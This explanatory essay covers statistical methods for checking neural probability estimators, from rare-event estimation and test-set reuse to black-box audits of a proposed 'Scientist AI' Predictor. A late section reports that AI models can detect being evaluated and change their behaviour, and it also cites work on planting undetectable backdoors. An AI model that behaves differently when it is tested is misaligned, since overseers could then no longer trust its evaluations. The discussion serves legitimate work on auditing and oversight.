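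*Multilevel splitting* replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability near one in a million, a tester could keep the 10% of cases closest to failure, make random variations of them, and repeat this for six rounds. The estimate is the product of the six fractions kept. The method needs a useful measure of closeness to failure, and each round's variations must follow the original distribution restricted to cases at least as close to failure as that round's cutoff.

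*Extreme-value extrapolation* uses only ordinary test cases. For many distributions, values of a quantity s above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(s > u + y | s > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

For example, s could be the distance between the true parameter and the posterior mean, in posterior standard deviations. The tester estimates the scale σ and the tail shape ξ from the cases above u, then extends the curve. If 1% of cases lie above u, the value exceeded once in a million cases is u + 9.2σ when ξ is close to 0, but u + 26.5σ when ξ is 0.2. With 10,000 test cases, only 100 lie above u and the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the tester can barely distinguish these two answers. The method also assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the observed cases, which may be false for a network that behaves differently on unusual inputs.

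In the example with theories A and B, a tester can also select only simulated datasets for which the scorer gives B a probability of about one in a million, and count how many came from B. If the exact probability is 0.1%, then 3,000 such datasets include at least one from B 95% of the time. Even one would be strong evidence of an error, because the chance of seeing any would be only 0.3% if the scorer were right. Exposing this error therefore takes thousands of selected datasets, whereas confirming a correct score of one in a million takes about three million. The tester may have to simulate many more datasets to find enough with such scores.

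### Using a network's internal values

These methods can all treat the network as a black box. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) also tests methods that use the network's internal values. Wu and Hilton asked how often a small language model would choose a particular token, a word or piece of text, on random input from a specified distribution. The tokens they tested had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could then use only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

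Two of the methods used importance sampling, with a search for inputs that made the token more likely. The third recorded the network's final internal values, split each record into two parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is unbiased only if the two parts are independent. The fourth fitted a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, then extended the curve into the tail.

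Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. The normal curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using known probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not normally have.

They still see a need for methods that don't search for examples. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it would still be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

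Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the internal values, fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to them and moving in steps towards the region where the model would output the token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting was more accurate than recombination on models with one and four layers, and about as accurate on a model with two. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting is also biased if the fitted distribution is wrong.

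In principle, such methods could estimate how often a scorer gives the true theory a probability of less than one in a million. That would be much harder than these experiments, which used small models and a single output token.

### Neural likelihood ratios in particle physics

*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) describes how to use learned likelihood ratios at the Large Hadron Collider. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H\*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024) applies the method to real collisions that produced four electrons or muons. The parameter μ is the strength of the signal from Higgs bosons far from their usual mass. The Standard Model of particle physics predicts μ = 1, while μ = 0 means no such signal. The physicists use networks because quantum interference changes the data in a way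 that no single summary statistic captures for every μ.

For each physical process, the physicists train 100 to 700 networks. They divide the simulated events into ten groups and score each group with the average of 10 to 70 networks trained on the other nine, so that no network scores an event from its own training set. Otherwise, the ratios for rare events would be overconfident. They also use the ratios to reweight simulated events from one value of μ to another, and compare the result with events simulated at the new value. A separate classifier could not tell the two sets apart, but according to the measurement paper, this test covers only a limited range of possible events. When the physicists replaced one of the main simulations with a version from different software, they still got the right value of μ.

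The physicists obtain confidence levels with the Neyman construction described earlier, using a test statistic built from the learned ratios and many pseudo-experiments at each value of μ. If the pseudo-experiments are realistic, inaccurate ratios would make the analysis less sensitive but leave its confidence levels correct. However, the physicists create the pseudo-experiments by resampling a large set of simulated events, and ratios learned by networks determine how often each event appears. An error in those ratios could therefore distort both the test statistic and the distribution it is compared with, so the reweighting checks are essential.

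The measurement found evidence for the signal at 2.5 sigma, compared with an expected 1.3 sigma. An earlier analysis of the same data with histograms reached 0.8 sigma. In the pseudo-experiments, the one- and two-sigma thresholds for the test statistic were 1.99 and 5.18, close to the 1.97 and 5.19 given by the standard large-sample formula. This supports the formula at one and two sigma, but not at five sigma.

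The method paper uses 15,000 pseudo-experiments for each distribution it shows. On average, about 93 of them would fall beyond 2.5 sigma, but only 0.004 beyond five. The paper estimates that fitting a few thousand events takes on the order of ten minutes on one processor core. At that rate, fitting 35 million pseudo-experiments once each would take about 670 core-years, or more than three weeks on 10,000 cores. A five-sigma claim would therefore have to use a very large computation or a rare-event method, or rely on the large-sample formula.

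Benevedes, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* that learned ratios may be biased or poorly calibrated, and that a realistic analysis may need thousands of networks. They prefer to train a network to sort events into categories (48 in a Gaussian test) and use only the number of events in each. These counts follow Poisson distributions with means estimated from simulations. A poor network would make the measurement less sensitive but would not invalidate its likelihood. In their tests, the method lost very little sensitivity compared with learned ratios. It also makes five-sigma claims easier to check, because physicists can generate the counts directly from Poisson distributions instead of running the networks on every simulated event. Such claims would still depend on accurate expected counts,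 especially in categories with little background.

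## What is a passed check worth once it has guided the choice of model?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the test cases played no part in choosing the estimator. In practice, researchers often train many networks, run a calibration check on each, and keep one that passes. This can weaken the evidence in two ways. *Selection on noise* favours estimators that did well by chance on those test cases, and repeating the check on new cases corrects for this. *Selection for blind spots* favours estimators whose errors the check cannot detect, so repeating the same check on new cases does not help.

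### The luckiest of fifty estimators

Suppose a researcher trains 50 estimators whose 95% regions all truly cover 93%, and tests each one on its own 500 simulated cases. The standard error of each measured coverage is 1.1 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent results is usually a little over two standard errors above the average, so the highest-scoring estimator would appear to cover about 95.5%. A one-sided 5% test would reject each estimator about 60% of the time, so about 20 would pass. On 500 new cases, the highest-scoring estimator's measured coverage would average 93%.

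Researchers usually test all their networks on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. Similar networks tend to miss the same cases, so an easy test set, one with few difficult cases, raises all their results together and gives little reason to prefer one. If any two of the 50 estimators share about 80% of their misses, the best result averages a little over 94%. However, an easy test set still inflates the chosen estimator's result along with the others.

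*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a widely used benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By accounting for this similarity, the researchers could guarantee accurate results for about four times as many classifiers on the same 50,000 test images.

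After choosing an estimator, the researcher can avoid this bias by simulating new cases and reporting only the result on those, which takes little computation with an amortized network. If the test cases are real outcomes, as with the forecasts discussed earlier, new ones may take years to arrive. Setting aside half of 500 outcomes for a final test also avoids the bias, but it raises the standard error of the measured coverage at the 95% level from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

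### Errors that new cases confirm

Suppose the candidates in the Gaussian example are an estimator whose standard deviation is 2% too small and one that returns the prior. The first covers 94.5% and provides almost all of the available 0.35 nats of information, while the second covers exactly 95% and provides none. A researcher who picks the coverage closest to 95% will choose the prior if the test is large enough, and further tests will confirm that choice.

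A milder example comes from a particle physics competition described in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024). Entrants estimated the strength of a Higgs boson signal, with a 68.27% interval, from simulated collisions with unknown distortions. The score rewarded narrow intervals and penalized coverage more than two standard errors from the target, with a heavier penalty for low coverage. The true strength never exceeded 3, so cutting off the intervals at 3 made them narrower without lowering coverage. This would be meaningless in a real measurement, where nobody knows such a limit. The organizers ran the final evaluation on new simulated events, but the true values came from the same range, so cutting off the intervals still helped.

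### Training with a coverage penalty

Training can select for blind spots much more efficiently than a person comparing 50 networks, because it adjusts every weight to reduce the loss. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, put coverage into the loss itself. For each training pair in a batch of N, they estimate a, the posterior probability of all parameter values with a lower density than the true one. These values should be uniform, as in the coverage test, so the method sorts them and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

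λ × (1/N) Σ (i/N − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the i-th smallest value. An overconfident estimator often gives the true parameter a low density, which makes the values of a too small. A conservative version of the penalty therefore includes only terms where aᵢ is below i/N. Counting and sorting do not provide useful gradients, so Falkiewicz and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations.

They tested the conservative version on six benchmark simulators with eight simulation budgets each. With NRE, coverage was conservative except on the SLCP problem with 1,024 simulations. The networks usually gave the true parameters a higher log probability than balanced NRE did. With NPE, coverage on the gravitational-wave problem was too low at every budget, which they attribute to too small a λ. The version that aims for exact calibration helped on only some problems.

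A network can minimize the penalty by returning the prior, so the usual loss has to keep the network informative. A larger λ makes the network's estimates more cautious but less informative. The penalty also measures coverage on the training pairs, so a network that has memorized them looks conservative because it gives their true parameters a high density. This may help to explain why a coverage penalty left coverage too low on new cases in the cosmology test described earlier.

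Falkiewicz and colleagues estimate a from only 16 draws from the prior, which they weight by posterior density. If the posterior occupies 1% of the prior, 85% of such sets have no draw inside it, and the true value then looks more central than it is. For the final evaluation, they compute coverage by a different method to avoid overfitting to the metric. This protects against errors in the 16-draw estimate, but both methods measure the coverage of highest-density regions, so neither can detect errors that leave that coverage unchanged.

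### Ratio coverage

In *Generalizing Coverage Plots for Simulation-Based Inference*, Lipp, Miller and colleagues (2026) also built a training objective that encourages coverage. It is based on a neural-network estimate of the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They found that an estimated posterior can easily pass coverage tests when it is far from the exact one, and they conclude that a coverage plot is not, in general, a reliable indicator of the posterior's fit.

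As an alternative, they propose a *ratio coverage plot*, which uses an estimate of the ratio between the estimated and exact posterior densities. Ranking by the exact ratio would expose any error. For example, the estimator that receives |x| instead of x passes an ordinary coverage test, but ranking by the exact ratio of true to estimated density puts the true θ above a random posterior draw 65% of the time instead of 50%.

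Ratio coverage requires learning the ratio. Lipp and colleagues report that standard algorithms can do this, but a ratio network that also receives |x| would miss the error. How well ratio coverage detects errors that the ordinary plot misses therefore depends on how accurate the learned ratio is. If researchers use ratio coverage to choose among many estimators, they will favour those whose errors the ratio network fails to learn.

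### How often can researchers reuse a test set?

When new cases are unavailable, statistical theory can limit the damage from selection on noise. It matters whether the researcher fixes all the estimators in advance or chooses each one after seeing earlier results. The second case is called *adaptive*. The theory applies to any average of numbers between 0 and 1, including coverage, which averages a 1 for each hit and a 0 for each miss.

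*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an adaptive analyst can exploit exact scores. The analyst repeatedly submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, the vote would appear to be about 57% accurate, although the analyst used no knowledge of the subject.

Their own method, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This keeps the analyst from learning from small random differences. The table shows how the worst errors grow with the number of queries k for a test set of n = 10,000 cases. It leaves out constant factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

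| What the analyst receives | Size of worst error | 50 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, estimators fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 2 points | 3 points |
| Exact scores, estimators chosen adaptively | √(k/n) | 7 points | 32 points |
| The Ladder's best score, estimators chosen adaptively | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | 11 points | 12 points |

The Ladder's guarantee is useful only after many queries. The Ladder also tracks the lowest average loss, so it suits a bounded prediction score better than coverage, which can be too high or too low.

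*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, a method that can estimate any average. It compares the average on the training set with the average on the *holdout set*, the cases reserved for testing. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy holdout averages, it returns no more averages of either kind.

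In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues assigned labels at random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. They used 10,000 holdout cases both to choose 500 input variables and to test the resulting classifier, which appeared to be over 63% accurate. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate.

In the worst case, a test set of n cases that returns exact scores can become useless after roughly n adaptive queries. Adding noise to the scores raises the limit to roughly n². Blum and Hardt cite results showing that, under a standard computational assumption, no efficient method can answer many more than n² such queries accurately. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best score.

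These limits describe how the numbers grow, not how many cases a particular project needs. Suppose a researcher wants 50 adaptive coverage results, all within 2 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. With a Thresholdout budget of ten, the theorem requires about 320 million holdout cases. Using new cases for every estimator gives the same guarantee with about 475,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues used much less cautious settings in their experiment and say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. For anyone with a fast simulator, generating new cases is the better option.

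For real outcomes, a simpler result from the same paper may be more useful. If a tester reveals only whether each estimator passed, ten answers have at most 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose any faulty estimator chosen in advance would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing a strict final test on the same outcomes. If those ten answers guide the choice, a faulty estimator's chance of passing is at most 1,024 times as high, or about one in a thousand.

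### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Machine-learning benchmarks have held up much better than the worst case suggests. Mania and colleagues report that when other researchers collected new ImageNet test images, accuracy fell, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test data. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder algorithm.

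The results are less reassuring for automated searches. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of searches over training settings to look for *overtuning*, in which a search replaces one choice with another that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. Among searches that achieved a noticeable improvement at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was no better than the initial one. They were particularly concerned about small datasets.

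Calibration checks are often closer to these small datasets than to ImageNet. The previous section included tests with 90, 200 and 500 cases, and an error of two percentage points in coverage can matter. The benchmark results also concern accuracy, mostly how programs rank, whereas a scientist needs to know the actual coverage of one estimator.

The Higgs competition gives some direct evidence about coverage. According to *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025), the two leading entries had final coverage of 66.8% and 67.0%, slightly below the 68.27% target. The scoring rule may have encouraged this, since entrants could narrow their intervals without penalty until coverage fell two standard errors below the target. The two entries' scores fell from 0.878 and 0.823 in the public evaluation to −0.582 and −0.576 in the final one, but this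 drop does not measure overfitting, because the final evaluation also used 1,000 trials instead of ten.

### What to report after a search

The final test should use cases that had no influence on any decision. With a simulator, the safest way is to generate them after the network, its sampler and any recalibration are final. Benato and colleagues kept 120 million simulated collisions private for future checks of this kind. If the estimator fails and the researcher changes it, the used cases should become validation data, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends for old benchmark test sets.

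Even with new cases, a researcher who repeats the final test until something passes may accept an estimator whose coverage is too low. An estimator with 93% coverage passes the 500-case test about 40% of the time, so it has a nearly 80% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The report should therefore list every final test, including the failures.

The researcher should also report how many variants they tried, counting random starts, stopping times, penalty weights and recalibration methods as well as network designs. Suppose the only evidence is a measured coverage of 95.5% on 500 cases. If the researcher tested one estimator, its true coverage is probably at least 94%. If it was the best of 50 estimators fixed in advance, a standard correction for multiple tests lowers this bound to about 92%. If the researcher chose variants after seeing earlier results, the count shows only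 how much they searched, and testing the chosen estimator on new cases is a better remedy.

Selecting networks with a check can favor those whose errors the check misses, so the final check needs to be a different one. One reasonable approach is to select networks by the average log probability they assign to the true parameters on validation cases, which does not reward returning the prior. The researcher can then certify the chosen network with rank and coverage tests that were not used in the selection. The KL-based measures described earlier can also be used for selection, although a network that returns the prior can pass the simplified version.

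The final check should include a test quantity computed from the raw data, for the reasons given earlier. Once the network is fixed, a second person could choose this quantity, or a new rule for placing the reference points in a random-point test, so that nobody could have tuned the network to that choice. An obscure quantity may respond only weakly to the errors that matter, so the tester should first confirm that it detects faults of the relevant size introduced on purpose.

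## How much can outside tests certify about a scorer nobody can read?

Even a careful final test shows only what the scorer returned for the inputs tried. That may be enough for an estimator of two cosmological parameters, because a simulator can supply test cases close to the real observation. Testing is much harder for a network meant to assign a probability to any statement about the world.

### A network that scores any theory

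The "Scientist AI" mentioned at the start is the main proposal for such a network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a world model that generates theories and weights them by Bayes' rule, using a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down. An amortized network, called the inference machine, then answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

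According to the paper, people should be able to read the theories, but often not the reasoning behind a probability. The paper compares the network to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges everyday flows by intuition that is hard to put into words. Training may also miss a good theory entirely, as someone searching with only an altimeter could miss a mountain.

Calibration also doesn't help if it is measured on the wrong question. Suppose 90% of articles on some topic assert a claim that is false. A network that gives a 90% probability to "the next article will assert this claim" is perfectly calibrated, but 90% is not the probability that the claim is true.

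*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a more formal version of the design. The training data would record most text as "this source claimed X", and the network, called the Predictor, would infer whether X is true. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

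Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in 2025 to develop the design. Its website calls the system's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable", but the 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to future work and gives requirements but no algorithm for converting the training text. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, describes the system as still being built.

Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities a scorer gives to "X is true" and "someone claimed X", or checking that the probability stays the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated. These checks need no answer key. If a scorer gives a statement 70% and its negation 50%, at least one of the numbers is wrong. But a scorer can pass consistency checks and still give wrong probabilities.

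### What the harm bounds assume

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how accurate the probabilities might have to be. They want a safeguard that blocks any action that might be too likely to cause harm. Because the true theory is unknown, the safeguard uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives.

To build this set, it ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. The paper proves that if

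α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set however much data arrives. The highest probability of harm in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

This theorem assumes that the posterior is exact, that the true theory is on a countable list, and that its prior probability is above zero. The paper lists amortized posterior estimation and the errors it would introduce as open problems.

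Those errors could matter a great deal in the paper's experiment, a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely settings of the unknown reward rule. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000, so the set may need to keep the true theory even when its posterior probability is that low. A network that scored the true theory a thousand times too low would drop it, and the guarantee would fail. An ordinary calibration test could easily miss this error, as the earlier arithmetic on rare misses showed.

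The guarantee also has a drawback. In the experiment, the safeguard rejected almost every action when α was close to 0. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and harm was frequent.

### What a passed test licenses

Suppose a tester fixes a scorer, draws n independent cases from a distribution 𝒟, and records an error between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Then, with at least 95% confidence,

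| average error over 𝒟 − average error in the test | ≤ √( log 40 / (2n) )

The margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.4 for 10,000, and it is narrower when errors are rare. The formula applies regardless of how the scorer works, which is the main strength of black-box checks.

The result covers untested cases from 𝒟, but only as a group, so a scorer with a 1% error rate could make all its errors on one kind of theory. The result also applies only to the tested version of the scorer, the kind of error recorded, and 𝒟. For a scorer of open-ended hypotheses, 𝒟 is the hardest of these to supply, because nobody today can randomly sample the theories that scientists will propose in ten years.

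### Two scorers with identical test results

In the Gaussian example, suppose scorer A returns the exact posterior, N(x/2, 1/2), for every x. Scorer B does the same, except that when |x| > 5 it reverses the sign of the mean and returns N(−x/2, 1/2).

Such extreme values occur in about 0.04% of cases, so there is a 67% chance that 1,000 test cases include none. If so, A and B return the same posterior for every test case, and no rank test, coverage plot, classifier or other analysis of those posteriors can distinguish them. Yet if the real observation is x = 6, A gives a 99.999% probability that θ is positive, and B gives 0.001%.

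If the input is a single number, a tester who suspects that large values are a problem can easily simulate some. But an input with just 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible values, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

The reason to prefer A therefore has to come from outside the test, such as from knowledge of how the scorer was built. Suppose the tester initially gives B a probability of 1%, and a single extreme case would expose it. If the scorer passes a test of 1,000 cases, that probability falls only to 0.7%.

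Bengio and colleagues try to supply such a reason in their 2026 paper. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safeguard that withholds risky answers, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor misjudges 100 messages to each user. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

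Bengio and colleagues note that the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the argument for a small R depends heavily on how closely errors are related. Scorer B gets every large x wrong because of one simple rule. If a single fault could likewise cause all 10,000 misjudgements, the share might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues accept that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries.

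### Errors that depend on being tested

Scorer B's error depends only on x. So if x has the same distribution in tests and in real use, the error is equally common in both, and a large enough test will find it.

If a scorer is wrong on 1% of real questions but never on questions that look like tests, no number of test cases will reveal the errors. This can happen without any motive. For example, simulated data may lack the glitches of real recordings, and a network may have come to rely on their absence. The behaviour could also be strategic, since Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour.

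The possible gap depends on how easy it is to distinguish test inputs from real ones. Suppose the best possible classifier would be right a fraction a of the time, given equal numbers of each. If the right answers depend on the inputs in the same way in both settings, then

error rate in use ≤ error rate in tests + (2a − 1)

Even if test questions can be distinguished from those in ordinary use with only 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, the scorer's error rate could be 10 percentage points higher in use than in testing. A tester can train a classifier to estimate that accuracy, but the scorer may respond to differences the classifier misses. A safer test uses real questions whose answers become known later, mixed in with ordinary use.

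The Predictor is designed to keep no memory of earlier queries, so it could not recognize a test from the sequence of questions. Other clues might come from outside the questions. In a study on LawZero's website, language models could identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their internal activations. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers often use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect training without any clue from the data, and more realistic test questions would not prevent this.

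### Is outside access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for the claim in its title. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It notes that black-box tests work for any kind of model and argues that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true for the queries the auditor tried, if the system responds to them the same way outside an audit.

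One could reply to Casper and colleagues that science has always required instruments to be reliable, not readable. Many people who could not explain how a thermometer works trust it because it agrees with known standards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* comes close to this view when it accepts answers that nobody can fully interpret, as people do with expert intuition.

The comparison is a good defence of black-box tests within the range they cover. Outside that range, people usually trust an instrument because they understand how it works. A scientist who has checked a thermometer at 0 and 100 degrees can trust it at 50 because the liquid is known to expand smoothly in between. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and scorer B shows what can happen without such understanding. A thermometer also can't react to being calibrated. Casper and colleagues therefore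 seem to have the better argument about a scorer of new theories, whose most valuable answers would concern cases unlike any in the test.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant faults that no feasible outside test would find and that, in one setting, even full access to the model would not reveal.

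### Calibrated against a stated class of tests

Ordinary calibration is a weak requirement, and a guarantee for every input is out of reach. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) proposes a standard in between. A test A receives a case i together with an outcome, and returns 1 or 0. The outcome is either the real one or one drawn at random using the predictor's probability for that case. The predictor meets the standard for a class of tests 𝒜 if, for every A in the class,

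| P( A = 1 with the real outcome ) − P( A = 1 with the drawn outcome ) | ≤ ε

None of the tests in the class can then do much to distinguish reality from the predictor's account of it.

The choice of class determines which errors the standard rules out. The estimator that receives |x| instead of x and always gives a 50% probability that θ is positive illustrates this.

| Test returns 1 if | Real outcomes | Drawn outcomes | Difference |
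|---|---|---|---|
| θ is positive | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| x and θ are both positive | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| x is above 5 and θ is positive | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

If ε is 1 percentage point, the estimator meets the standard when the class contains only the first test, but fails when the class also contains the second.

The number of cases a tester needs grows slowly with the number of tests. Suppose a tester wants to measure the difference to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. By a standard bound, about 18,000 cases are enough for one test, and about 88,000 are enough for a million tests at once, if the tester chooses all the tests in advance.

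The tests can also reflect the decisions scientists will make. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) builds tests from loss functions, such as one that counts wrongly rejecting a theory as twenty times as bad as wrongly keeping it. Each test compares the loss from acting on the predictor's probabilities with the loss from a competing decision rule. If the predictor passes, acting on its probabilities is at most ε worse on average than following any of the competing rules. A scientist who only needs to decide which theories to keep may find this guarantee more useful than a general claim of calibration.

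In the most demanding version, 𝒜 contains every test that a computer could run efficiently. A scientist could not then refute the predictor by observation alone, but large errors in rare cases can still fit within ε. Scorer B differs from the exact posterior in only 0.04% of cases, so no test can produce a difference larger than 0.04 percentage points. B therefore meets the standard at ε = 0.1 percentage points against every possible test, even though it is badly wrong at x = 6. To rule out such errors, the tester would have to apply the standard separately to rare groups of cases, which requires enough examples from each group.

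The framework also makes the dispute over access more precise by treating more access as a larger class of tests. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the basic version, in which a test receives only the case and the outcome. Stronger versions also give the test the predictor's probability or the program that computes it.

### What stronger evidence would take

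If the likelihood can be computed, a scientist can check the scorer's answer for the real data without a sample of similar cases. Importance sampling provides this check for a posterior over parameters, and the Bayes factor provides it for a comparison of two theories. In the earlier coin example, 14 heads in 20 tosses multiply the odds of theory B, which favours heads, by 1.5⁸, or about 26. A scorer that starts with equal odds should therefore give B a probability of 96%.

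Few theories written in ordinary language allow such a calculation, and those that do may not be representative. In the Scientist AI design, the inference machine would itself estimate the likelihoods. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that it would underestimate likelihoods for theories that take a lot of computation to apply. For large molecules, it would favour approximate chemical theories over the equations of quantum physics. True theories that are hard to compute would be especially likely to be scored too low. They would also be the hardest to check, and a test set of theories that are easy to compute would miss this bias.

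Code and training records can reveal faults that outputs do not. The estimator that loses the sign of x passes every coverage test, but a programmer could find the faulty line in its preprocessing code. Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They say this is hard to certify from black-box behaviour, but an inspector could read the training objective and the rule for choosing which version of the network to keep.

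Written rules matter most when a prediction affects its own outcome. Suppose publishing a 90% probability of a bank run would cause a run 90% of the time, and publishing 10% would cause one 10% of the time. Either forecast would be calibrated, so no calibration test can show whether someone chose between them for a bad reason. In the Scientist AI design, code outside the Predictor makes this choice. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies the same problem, notes that the design requires the criteria for such choices to be written in advance and open to audit.

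Comparing independently built scorers can provide evidence about questions with no known answer. If two scorers disagree on 4% of yes-or-no questions, at least one of them is wrong on 2% or more. Agreement is harder to interpret because both scorers may make the same mistake. If each is wrong on 1% of questions and their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer about once in 10,000 questions. If they share half their errors, they do so about once in 200. Scorers trained on the same scientific literature could easily share that many, so a second scorer is most useful if a different team builds it from different data.

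Repeated training runs are easier to arrange but less independent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using them to search for dangerous Predictors, and acknowledge that such searches can refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare but can't confirm it on their own. If twenty runs produced no dangerous Predictor, testers could rule out only rates above 14% with 95% confidence, and only if they could recognize a dangerous Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.
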